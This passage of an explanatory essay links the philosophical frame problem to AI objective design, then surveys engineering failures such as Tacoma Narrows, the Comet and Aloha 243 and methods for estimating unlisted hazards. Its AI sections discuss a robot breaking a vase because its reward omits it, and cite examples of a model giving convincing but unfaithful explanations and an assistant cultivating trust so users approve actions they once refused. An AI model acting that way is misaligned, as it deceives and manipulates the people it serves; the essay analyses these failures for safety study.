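The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the difficulty has no limit in principle, because anything might turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action, just as any observation might turn out to bear on a scientific theory. His point is about knowing what to look for, not how fast memory can retrieve it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody must first have a reason to search for those two words together.

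If anything could be relevant, as Fodor claims, then no list can be guaranteed complete. Relevance may still be predictable in ordinary cases, and a good list may miss little. Fodor's argument therefore matters more to designers who need a guarantee than to those who need a system to do well on average.

### Fridgeons

Fodor also attacked the default itself, which lets programs presume that things stay the same because most things generally do. He argued that whether most things stay the same depends on which things one counts. For example, he defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off seems to change almost nothing, but it changes a property of every particle in the universe, since none of them is a fridgeon any longer.

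One short logical formula can describe the effect on all fridgeons. It is harder to explain why fridgeons should not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this difficulty with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. In both cases, an inference that looks sound works only with the right vocabulary, and nothing in the inference identifies that vocabulary.

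Fridgeons are a philosopher's invention that nobody would include in a reward function, but the opposite mistake, leaving out a property that matters, is common. By the criteria that Midgley's group used for refrigerants, a leak of CFCs into the open air changed nothing important. Such a leak counted as important only after chemists began to describe it in terms of ozone. Whether an action has few effects therefore depends on which properties the designer chooses to consider, as well as on what happens in the world.

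### From predicting changes to knowing which ones matter

R1 failed at prediction. Its goal of survival already ruled out being blown up, so it would have left the wagon where it was if it had predicted the explosion. The office robot that breaks a vase, in the example from Amodei and colleagues, fails because its objective omits the vase. Even if its designers completely solved the frame, ramification and qualification problems, and it could forecast the path of every shard, it would still take the route through the vase because breaking the vase doesn't lower its score.

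A solution to the technical frame problem specifies which properties each action changes, and an objective assigns values to those changes. Both rely on a default for unmentioned properties, which stay the same in the logic and have zero weight in the reward function. Either default will be correct for most properties, since painting a chair leaves most of the world unchanged and nobody minds exactly where the dust in the room settles.

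The two defaults differ in whether the system can detect that they are wrong. If a robot presumes that the spoon is still in the cupboard, it may later look there and find nothing, which gives it or its designers a reason to correct the model. If the reward function wrongly gives the vase a weight of zero, the robot can break the vase exactly as forecast and still get a high score. Nothing in the system's own records indicates an error, so the information has to come from a person who cares about the vase. Better prediction helps only if the forecast includes properties that reveal the damage and a designer reads it and realises that the objective needs changing.

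*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes avoiding side effects as a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and it is impractical to penalise all the bad ones explicitly. Turner would like designers to have to specify only what a system should do, not everything it shouldn't. The comparison is accurate about the length of the list but less so about the remedy. A single default can replace 99,500 frame axioms because they all have the same form ("this property stays as it was"), but harmful effects have no common form. A housekeeping robot should move the plates but not rearrange the furniture, while for a removal company's robot, rearranging the furniture is the job. The nearest equivalent of the law of inertia would be a rule that penalises any change the task doesn't require. Impact penalties, including Turner's own,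 roughly follow this idea, and they have the fridgeon problem to the extent that the size of a change depends on the features used to measure it.

Some philosophers treat alignment as a whole in this way. They see the designer's task as less to write down values than to build a system that finds the same things relevant that people do. This view fits variables that designers overlook, such as people sleeping on the floor, which a system with a human sense of relevance might have noticed on its own. It fits less well with variables that designers leave out because of cost or difficulty of measurement, such as passengers' comfort in driving, which everyone already agrees is relevant.

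The reading also leaves out motivation. Turner considers the common reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would know what its designers wanted. Turner answers that it may well know, but that this will not change what it does unless its objective gives that knowledge some weight. A system could be excellent at working out what people find relevant and use this only to predict what they will complain about.

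### Whether a system's own use makes its objective out of date

The argument so far assumes that the world stays much as the designers found it. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for advanced AI. It describes what it calls the extended frame problem, in which any fixed encoding of values will fit poorly with situations that the system's own operation creates, because nobody can anticipate what will be relevant in a world that does not exist yet. The paper combines this with two other arguments, one about whether facts about behaviour can establish what people ought to want, and one about whether human values fit on a single scale.

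Spizzirri's main examples concern words that come to cover two different things. In one, designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to produce clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect its internal processing, and these satisfy the objective as well as faithful ones do. In another, designers require an assistant to obtain consent, meaning explicit approval. Training has favoured winning users' trust, because trusting users are easier to help. Users grow attached to the assistant and approve actions they would once have refused. Spizzirri holds that retraining on new human ratings will not fix this, because the raters are still using the old concepts.

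The examples don't quite support such a strong claim. People distinguished convincing explanations from true ones long before language models existed, and courts have long set aside agreements that one party obtained by exploiting another's trust. The designers in these stories had the concept but either overlooked it or had no way to measure it. Spizzirri's remark that human raters can't reliably detect an unfaithful explanation suggests that the problem was measurement.

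A narrower version of the argument survives this objection, because some variables matter only when a system is in wide use. CFCs from millions of refrigerators seriously damaged the ozone layer, though those from a single refrigerator would have had a negligible effect. Similarly, Spizzirri notes that whether a human wrote a given text became a pressing question once millions of people were generating text with AI. Designers who test a single copy of a system will not see these effects, however carefully they look. The concern is small for a chess program, which doesn't change what counts as checkmate, but it grows with the range of things a system does and the number of people who use it.

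Spizzirri argues that continually revising the objective produces only a "moving trap", since each new version is as vulnerable to the next change as the last one was. That is true, so no version will be final, but it doesn't show that each version is dangerous while it lasts. Tax codes and building regulations always lag somewhat behind events, but they are still mostly effective. The danger depends on how much harm a system does between when its objective stops fitting and when someone notices, and on whether anyone can undo it. By that test, the consent example is more worrying than the transparency example, because the people best placed to notice the harm are the ones giving their approval.

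Spizzirri concedes that current methods of specifying values make systems more helpful and less harmful, and claims only that these methods cannot guarantee good behaviour as systems become more capable and meet new situations. Spizzirri would prefer a system's values to develop through interaction, but designers would still have to choose the training environments and criteria of success in advance, so they would face the same problem. Spizzirri answers that researchers can study and reduce the risks of this development by observation, but they can do the same with the failures of written objectives.

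### Managing without a complete list

People don't list the effects of their actions, yet most of what they do turns out acceptably. Dennett explains that they plan sloppily but have two aids. They remember stories about other people's mistakes, such as painting oneself into a corner, and they check their progress as they go. Someone moving a piano upstairs often meets an obstacle they could have foreseen, then backs up and tries another way. Checking progress works only if the error shows while there is still time to go back. Using the stories requires recalling the right one at the right moment, which Dennett recognised as the relevance problem again.

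Defenders of bounded rationality, the view that good reasoning has to respect limits on time and computing power, go further. They hold that stopping before every consequence has been considered is not a defect, because no reasoner could do otherwise. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how reasoners manage to stop at the right point. That is a fair question about the human mind, and philosophers have tried to answer it. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, proposes that sentences of natural language bring together the outputs of separate mental systems, and argues that a computer could do this in a feasible amount of time. An engineer can often do without the explanation, because if a robot's habits of attention work in a particular warehouse, it makes little practical difference that nobody can say why in general.

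Complete lists of effects have worked in small worlds that designers controlled. Shakey, an early robot at the research institute SRI, operated in surroundings so bare that its programmers could treat the frame axioms exhaustively, and chess has a fixed set of relevant facts. In such settings, a designer may also be able to list the variables that belong in a system's objective. This is less likely to succeed in people's homes or on the open internet, where designers now want to use AI.

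A language model trained on human text starts with an enormous stock of everyday facts, including many about what people mind. The AI systems Dennett described began with none, and had to be given even the fact that beer in a glass is no longer in the bottle. A language model doesn't need a rule saying that vases are breakable and that their owners would be upset. Tests of how well models use these facts have had mixed results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) found that several commercial models were good at sorting relevant from irrelevant facts in a short list, while *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes miss an unstated condition and sometimes apply one that is absent.

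This is the best reason to think that the old arguments overstate the difficulty for current systems. Dreyfus and Fodor were mainly attacking programs that stored facts as sentences and followed explicit rules about relevance, whereas a language model learns from examples which things go together. Philosophers dispute whether that removes the problem or only hides it. In practice, a designer can specify an objective by referring to "the user's reasonable wishes" and expect the model to fill in much of the detail. This helps less if the designer then trains the model hard on a reward that counts only finished tasks, since the model may still know about vases but learn to act without regard to them.

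Human text is also most useful for variables that some people know about but the designers don't. The makers of the robot vacuum cleaner might have learned from a model trained on Korean writing that some people sleep on floors. Midgley could not have learned about the risk to ozone from any text available in 1928.

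## How engineering failures revealed new variables

Engineers worked from incomplete specifications long before anyone wrote a reward function. A design code lists the loads that a bridge or an aircraft must bear and the margins of strength it must have. The code is a proxy for a broader aim, that the structure should not fail in use. After a serious failure, investigators usually conduct a post-mortem to identify the causes and recommend changes. Post-mortems record what the designers calculated, tested and left out, so they are good evidence of how people discover unlisted variables.

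Many of these cases follow the same sequence. Engineers take a successful design and make it longer, lighter or more highly stressed. A factor that was negligible in earlier versions then causes the structure to fail. Investigators name the factor and work out how to measure it, and regulators or designers add it to the rules.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had the third-longest suspended span in the world when it collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a light and slender deck. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, the span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, and each foot of deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 in New York. Investigators concluded that the design had followed accepted practice. But that practice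 took no account of how wind could set a light, flexible deck in motion, and this motion destroyed the bridge.

Engineers had once worried a great deal about wind. Henry Petroski, an engineer who writes about the history of design failures, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century. John Roebling, the designer of the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and added diagonal cables to his own bridges to limit movement. His generation also used stiffening trusses, rigid frameworks along the deck. These measures worked so well that by the 1900s the danger seemed remote. Later designers left out the diagonal cables, which they considered redundant, and gradually dropped the trusses too.

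Optimisation can similarly reduce an attribute that the objective omits. Making a bridge stiffer added weight and bulk, and the calculations left out the effect of stiffness on motion in the wind, so designers who wanted slimmer bridges kept reducing it. After the collapse, engineers began to research how wind affects long, slender structures. The replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

### The Comet, 1954

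The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a greater difference between inside and outside pressure. This difference, which engineers called P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and 2P without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½P and tested it to 2P.

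One reason for the higher figures was fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. De Havilland's engineers believed that a cabin able to survive 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the regulator agreed. They therefore relied on a strength test to judge the cabin's endurance.

The engineers also estimated the average stress across two or three inches of the metal skin near the window corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, less than half the 65,000 at which the alloy would break. They did not calculate the peak stress at the edge, because they thought no method was reliable enough and preferred to trust their tests.

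In 1953, as concern about fatigue in pressurised cabins grew, de Havilland took a front section of the Comet's fuselage that it had already tested to twice its working pressure and pressurised it about 16,000 more times. The section cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 pressurisations in total. De Havilland expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 flights, so the result seemed reassuring.

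On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while a committee looked for possible causes, including fire, gusts, faulty controls and fatigue in the wings. De Havilland's designers thought that 18,000 test pressurisations had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. The head of the regulator told the minister that modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, with only 900 pressurised flights, crashed near Naples and killed 21.

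Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then submerged a complete Comet in a tank and simulated flights by pumping water into the cabin. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin could fail without exploding and destroying the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin failed at a window corner after another 1,830 simulated flights. Measurements near the corner of a similar window implied a peak stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch. Wreckage from Elba showed signs of fatigue beside another window, in the cabin roof.

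De Havilland's test section had lasted about six times as long as this aircraft. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, attributes the difference to the earlier strength test on that section. Raising the pressure to 2P had changed the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had received this treatment, so the strength test had made the section unsuitable for the fatigue test that followed. The court of inquiry also noted that the section's windows were close to a stiff bulkhead that closed off its open end, which might have altered the stresses around them.

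British rules changed in July 1956 to call for a repeated loading test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243, 1988

By the time Boeing designed the 737, engineers understood that fatigue in a fuselage depends mainly on how often it is pressurised. According to John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), Boeing tested for this by pressurising half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks.

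Boeing had also planned for cracks that inspectors might miss. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into small panels. If a crack spread, the straps were supposed to turn it so that a flap of skin opened and let the pressure out safely. Boeing's engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. The holes stayed within the design limit of 40 inches, and the skin flapped open as intended.

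Neither test reproduced what happens to an old joint in salt air. On early 737s, adjoining sheets of skin overlapped by about three inches, with glue and three rows of rivets holding them together. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains that the glue was supposed to carry the load but often bonded badly. Moisture then got in and corroded the metal, which forced the sheets further apart. The load shifted to the rivets, and fatigue cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes, which engineers call multi-site damage. Each crack was small and hard to detect, but a row of them could suddenly join into one long crack.

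On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 was at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when an 18-foot length of its upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, most of them short hops between islands. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* notes that the design should have limited the damage to about 40 inches, but that its designers had not originally considered multi-site damage. Boeing's fatigue test reproduced the variable engineers already knew about, the number of pressurisations. But the test specimen was new, dry and properly glued, so it lacked the corrosion and poor bonding that made the cracks dangerous.

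The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the separated joints and fatigue damage. US regulators later required airlines to adopt corrosion control programmes, and manufacturers to show by full-scale fatigue tests that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within an aircraft's intended service life.

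### Sibly and Walker's study of bridges

Individual cases cannot show whether the sequence is common. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published *Structural accidents and their causes*, which examined 143 accidents and found a similar pattern in the failure of five established forms of bridge. Brady summarises the technical causes:

| Year | Bridge | Form | Main technical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
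| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Beams buckled sideways and twisted |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Members under compression buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | Wind set the deck in motion |
| About 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Imperfections and stresses left by welding made the plates buckle |

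Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had generally provided the strength that accepted methods required, but had unknowingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". A factor that was secondary in small bridges became primary in larger bridges of the same form. They also described how designers forgot the assumptions behind a method, and the range in which it was valid, while it kept succeeding.

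The wrought-iron ties on the Dee bridge contributed to its collapse by adding to the compression and bending in the beams, although engineers thought they gave the beams a reserve of strength. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) lists the conditions that Sibly found before these collapses: longer spans, more slender structures, more confidence in analysis and smaller safety factors, usually in combination.

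Some of the five cases fit better than others. The Tay and Quebec bridges fell at least partly because people did poor work by the standards of their own day. Petroski notes that none of the Tay Bridge's individual spans exceeded contemporary experience. Its engineer had assumed a maximum wind force perhaps a fifth of what struck it, and the president of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained. At Quebec, where 75 workers died, a royal commission found the project disorganised, and the principal consulting engineer had never visited the site.

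### The supposed 30-year cycle

The five dates are almost evenly spaced, with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years. Three dates drawn at random between 1847 and 1970 would produce four gaps of at least 28 years only about once in 1,400 tries. But the spacing isn't strong evidence of a cycle, because the five cases were picked out of 143 after the fact, and anyone who does that has a good chance of finding some regularity. Sibly and Walker offered the timing as a point for discussion, not as a serious observation.

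In the early 1990s, Petroski extended this idea to suggest that a major failure might come around 2000, most probably in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables attached directly to its towers. Spans of this type were quickly getting longer, and several had vibrated unexpectedly. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed around that time.

Petroski then argued that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999 because it swayed, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in 2000. Designers had not considered the small sideways push that people give with each step. As the bridges began to move, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made the movement worse. The Paris bridge's builders had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but this evidently did not reproduce the effect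 of a walking crowd.

The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's account of a secondary factor becoming primary, but they are weak support for the cycle, because including them means counting closures as well as collapses. Petroski also excludes the bridge that fell in Minneapolis in 2007, on the grounds that its connecting plates were simply too small. That is consistent with Sibly's definition, but there is so much room for judgement about which failures count that it is hard to see what would disprove the cycle. According to Brady, Petroski still considers cable-stayed bridges the most likely candidates for a failure around 2030.

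The usual explanation for the interval is that 30 years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to forget why their predecessors did things. Failures also pushed engineers towards new forms. They turned to cantilevers after the Tay collapse and to suspension bridges after Quebec, so each disaster may have begun the interval for the next form, which could produce a rough rhythm. This doesn't explain the footbridges, which are among the oldest kinds of bridge. Forgetting is well documented in the history of Tacoma Narrows, and it is a useful warning whether or not it happens at regular intervals.

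### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

Downer uses the Aloha accident to argue that some failures are unavoidable, and contrasts his argument with the sociologist Charles Perrow's earlier theory of unavoidable accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that complex systems will sometimes fail through unlucky combinations of trivial faults. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a tag hiding a warning light, a relief valve in the wrong position and a faulty indicator light together baffled the operators. Each fault was ordinary, and the exact combination was extremely unlikely. But a plant with millions of parts has so many possible combinations of faults that one of them is likely to cause trouble eventually.

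Perrow thought "normal accidents" were most likely in complex, tightly coupled systems, whose parts affect one another quickly and leave operators little time to intervene. He called them "normal" because he considered them inevitable in such systems, not because they are frequent.

Downer defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technical belief turns out to be false, although engineers had good reasons for holding it. It can come from a single component, such as a sheet of aluminium, and is most likely in designs that go beyond established theory and experience. It will probably recur until somebody corrects the belief, as seems to have happened with the Comets, and the correction protects every similar design. A normal accident, by contrast, is unlikely to happen again in the same way and teaches engineers little, since they already know that valves stick and lights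 fail.

Better testing cannot remove the risk altogether. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) argues that engineers can control only a finite number of factors in a test, while the number that might matter is potentially unlimited. This is close to Fodor's claim that anything might turn out to be relevant. Engineers must therefore choose which factors to reproduce, and they base that choice on the same theories they want to test. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, for example, the same belief about the largest possible earthquake informed both the design of the flood defences and the models regulators used to assess them, so the assessment couldn't expose the mistake. Downer acknowledges a dispute about whether better seismology was already available.

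Downer's argument that epistemic accidents exist is hard to reject. If some accidents result from false beliefs, and even well-supported beliefs can be false, then some accidents will happen to people who reasoned well. But the argument doesn't show how common these accidents are. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, come from organisational errors that better management could prevent. Downer also accepts that readers may dispute whether Aloha was an epistemic accident at all, and the history of the 737's joints gives them good reason to do so.

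### Whether failure was the only way to find out

Airlines first reported corrosion in the 737's lap joints in 1970. Boeing redesigned the joint in 1972 so that the rivets could carry the load, but the older aircraft kept flying. In 1974 Boeing asked airlines to inspect the old joints for fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet seen one in service. By 1987 cracks had appeared in several joints, and Boeing issued an alert with instructions for inspecting all of them. The FAA made the inspections compulsory only for the two joints it thought most likely to crack. An employee later testified that the amount of work had also influenced the decision. The FAA did not require inspections of the joint that failed on Flight 243.

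Downer replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Every working technology produces countless small anomalies, and engineers cannot treat them all as signs of disaster. This is a fair objection to lists of warnings compiled after an accident, but it has less force against steps that people took beforehand. Boeing's new joint and its instructions for inspecting the old ones show that its engineers already considered the problem serious, but not that anyone understood how suddenly the cracks could link up or that the tear straps would fail to stop them.

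The Comet's designers also had some warning. Between 1949 and 1951, unexpected failures in the wings of other transport aircraft had persuaded engineers to test wings under repeated loads. In October 1952 officials drafted a similar requirement for the cabins of military transports, and the civil regulator proposed one in June 1953, seven months before the Elba crash. De Havilland carried out its 16,000 extra pressurisations in response to this concern. A comparable test on an unused cabin would probably have exposed the weakness, since the aircraft in the tank lasted only 3,060 flights. The court of inquiry did not blame the designers, because they had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice.

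Designers may know about a missing variable, overlook it or lack the concept. When designing the Comet, De Havilland knew that stress would vary around a window but left out the peak because it had no calculation method it trusted. Cabin fatigue is harder to classify, since the engineers had considered it and wrongly believed that the strength test covered it. This case is closest to Aven's category of events that analysts judge too unlikely to matter. The engineers overlooked the effect of the strength test on the specimen.

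The failure to consider wind-induced motion at Tacoma Narrows was mainly an oversight, and an unusual one, because the profession had known about the danger and forgotten it. The Golden Gate Bridge had recently undulated slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge had oscillated badly enough to threaten damage. But engineers still didn't understand the motion well. When they added cables to other unsteady bridges in the late 1930s, they couldn't agree on where to attach them. A more careful designer in 1940 could have listed wind-induced motion as a hazard, but would have struggled to calculate it.

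Before the Aloha accident, Boeing and the FAA knew about corrosion and cracking in the joints, and regulators limited the inspections partly because of the work involved. Engineers also knew that small cracks formed around rivets, but they overlooked how quickly a row of these cracks could join.

In all three cases, unlike the discovery that CFCs damage the ozone layer, the general concepts were already available, so engineers could have identified the variables without a failure. The failures showed how much each variable mattered and created enough public pressure to change the rules. These are also the cases that engineers have studied most closely, and a hazard that someone noticed and quietly fixed is much less likely to be well known.

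When the cables of cable-stayed bridges began to vibrate, engineers fitted dampers, devices that absorb movement. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, where cables swung by as much as four feet, they fitted a damper to one cable, and it stayed steady while those around it swayed. They then installed dampers on the others. Petroski worried that such repairs might make engineers overconfident, because they could stop the vibration without fully understanding it.

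Downer's own example of a narrow escape also revealed a variable without a disaster. In the late 1990s a German company modified a soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol, and US regulators initially tested it in sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in soil containing living organisms, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Scientists dispute the extent of the wider danger, and the lead researcher withdrew a claim that regulators had formally approved field trials. But the experiment identified an omitted variable, the other life in the soil, before anyone released the bacterium.

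### What learning from failure requires

Engineers can learn from a failure only if someone survives it and can act on the lesson. The two crashes at Elba and Naples killed 56 people, but the airline could ground its remaining Comets, and other aircraft kept flying while investigators worked. The Millennium Bridge's closure embarrassed London, but the bridge was repaired and reopened in 2002. A modified organism that spread around the world would leave no comparable chance to stop and redesign. Even with aircraft, a whole fleet shares the same flaws, so every flight between the first accident and the discovery of its cause carries the same risk. The Comet that crashed near Naples had already been thoroughly modified, but the wrong parts had been changed.

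Investigators must also be able to recover the evidence. The Elba wreck lay in 420 to 600 feet of water. The navy searched for it with underwater television, the first use of the technology for this purpose, and recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight. An Italian fishing boat found the piece of roof that showed where the break-up had begun. The Naples wreck lay at about 3,300 feet, and almost none of it was recovered. The minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer about the cause (Hansard, 1955). Flight 243 landed with most of its structure intact. Downer suggests that if it had disappeared over the ocean, other 737s would have failed in the same way.

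A lesson from failure is useful only if later designs are similar enough for it to apply. The critical systems of modern airliners go more than a billion hours between failures. No manufacturer could show that by testing alone, because failures that rare would almost never appear in a test. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argues that airliners became this safe because the industry learned from decades of accidents and near misses while keeping its basic design stable. For example, manufacturers were slow to adopt composite materials, despite their advantages, because giving up aluminium meant giving up hard-won knowledge of how it fatigued and how to inspect and repair it.

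This explanation is hard to test because airliners changed in many other ways over the same period. Perrow even listed exotic new materials among the things that had made aircraft safer. Stability also didn't guarantee safety, since Flight 243 used a conventional aluminium aircraft with decades of experience behind it. But the argument requires only that what engineers learn from one aircraft should usually apply to the next, as with the fatigue rules that followed the Comet and Aloha accidents.

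Designers of something new have no record of accidents in very similar machines to draw on. Downer concludes that the safety of airliners gives no assurance that engineers can make reactors equally safe, because airliners became safe through a long history of such accidents. AI developers face a related difficulty, because they may already have replaced a model by the time they can explain why it failed.

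## Estimating the chance of hazards nobody has listed

Designers who lack the airlines' long record of accidents can still search for hazards before they build anything. They can also use a few statistical methods to estimate roughly how much they have missed.

### Two ways to build a list

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst divides a system into components, writes down what each one does, and works out how it could fail, why, and what would happen as a result. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) introduces a newer method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which the analyst diagrams which parts control which others, then considers how each command could be unsafe. A command might be missing or wrong, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough.

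STPA's supporters argue that serious accidents often don't begin with a broken part. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), few of the causes of an explosion at a Texas City plant were random device failures, and most of the failures that did occur came from poor maintenance procedures.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies both methods to a car's collision avoidance system. Sensors such as a radar and a camera detect obstacles, and a controller estimates the chance of a crash. If there is a risk, the system warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, a second controller applies the brakes and a third reduces the engine's torque.

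One FMEA entry concerns the component that calculates brake pressure. A software defect could make it fail, and the car might then not brake properly. The analysts gave this failure 4 out of 5 for severity, 3 for probability and 5 for detectability, and multiplied the scores to get a priority of 60 out of a possible 125. (Their scale gives higher scores to causes that existing checks are more likely to catch, which seems the wrong way round.)

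The STPA analysis of the same function starts from the brake command. If the command is missing, late or wrong, the car may crash. If it comes too early, the car brakes when it doesn't need to. The analyst then looks for causes, which include broken parts, delayed messages and a controller with an incomplete internal model of the situation.

FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were the same, so each method missed more than a quarter of the 30 found in total. For example, FMEA included an attacker posing as a sensor, which appears in none of the STPA hazards. Sulaman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods give similar results. One person did the STPA analysis, so some of the differences may be due to the analyst and not the method.

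Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. FMEA found 13 of the 22 hazards that STPA found, or 59 per cent. If it also found 59 per cent of all the hazards, there are about 36, including five or six that neither method found. This assumes the two searches were independent. If some hazards are hard to find by either method, the overlap is misleadingly large and the true total is higher than 36.

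Both methods are also limited by what their users already want from the system. In STPA, a state is hazardous if it violates the system's safety requirements, so an analyst who leaves out a requirement can also miss the hazards that would violate it. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, mention an argument that anti-lock brakes encourage drivers to brake later and harder because they feel protected. An analyst who considered only the braking equipment probably wouldn't think of this. Holloway and Johnson list new hazards from new technologies among the subjects that need research before anyone can be more confident that a hazard analysis is complete.

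### Known and unknown gaps in a risk model

Nuclear engineers use lists of hazards to calculate risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they identify events that could start an accident, trace what could follow, and combine the probabilities into figures such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls uncertainty about risks that the model leaves out "completeness uncertainty". It distinguishes this from uncertainty about the model's numbers and about which equations to use.

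Some of these gaps are known. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have left out fires started by earthquakes, thinking the risk negligible. They may also omit ageing and organisational problems because experts don't agree on how to model them. Analysts can sometimes deal with a known gap by calculating an upper limit on the risk it leaves out. Fires started by earthquakes, for instance, can't be more frequent than the earthquakes. If even the upper limit is small, the gap doesn't matter much.

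Nobody can calculate a limit for a gap they don't know about, so the NRC relies on other protections for unknown gaps, such as safety margins. A margin can protect against an unnamed hazard, but only if the hazard acts on the quantity that has the margin. The Comet's cabin had a generous margin against a single application of high pressure, but it failed after repeated applications of lower pressure.

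Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, try to put a number on the unknown part. They point out that early assessments of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. Their method starts with an overall estimate of the chance of failure, P_T, based on experience with similar systems. If P_K is the chance of failure from known causes, and known and unknown causes are independent, the chance of failure from unknown causes is

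P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

Suppose a risk model gives a new rocket a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing from known causes. Everett and Dezfuli note that even the best launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so it would be optimistic to expect a failure rate better than 1 in 500 from a new one. If we take 1 in 500 as the overall estimate, the chance of failure from unknown causes is about 1 in 670, or three-quarters of the total risk.

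An estimate of the chance of unlisted hazards is only as good as the comparison with similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli argue that anyone without an overall estimate has no grounds for even suspecting unknown causes. That seems too strong, because designers of an unprecedented system can know that hazard lists are usually incomplete without knowing how incomplete theirs is.

Carmakers face the same difficulty even when every part works as designed. For example, a working camera may be unable to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise because a vehicle's specification or performance is inadequate. It sorts driving scenarios into known or unknown and safe or hazardous, and has a separate clause on evaluating the unknown ones.

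*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the car industry association ASAM, says developers should show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unsafe ones that nobody has identified. They therefore need a way to estimate how often something new will happen.

### Using past surprises to predict new ones

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate this from records of past events. Sort the events into types, then count the types that have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is approximately

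(number of types seen once) / (number of events)

Suppose a company has 2,000 incident reports and 40 types of incident appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new type is 40/2,000, or 2 per cent, so about one of the next 50 reports should describe one.

To see why, pick one of the 2,000 reports at random and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been a surprise only if no other report was of the same type, which is true of 40 of them. If the next report comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being a surprise should also be about 40 in 2,000.

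The estimate depends on how people sort the reports. A company that files "braked too hard in rain" and "braked too hard in snow" as separate types will tend to have more types that appear only once, and so a higher estimate. This is a practical version of Fodor's fridgeon problem, in which how much has changed depends on which properties one counts.

The sorting matters even more when nobody has a concept for the missing variable. A repairer who reported a CFC leak in 1950 would have filed it under "leaks", which already had plenty of entries. Thousands of such reports would have brought the estimate close to zero, even though every leak was damaging the ozone layer.

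### What a clean record can prove

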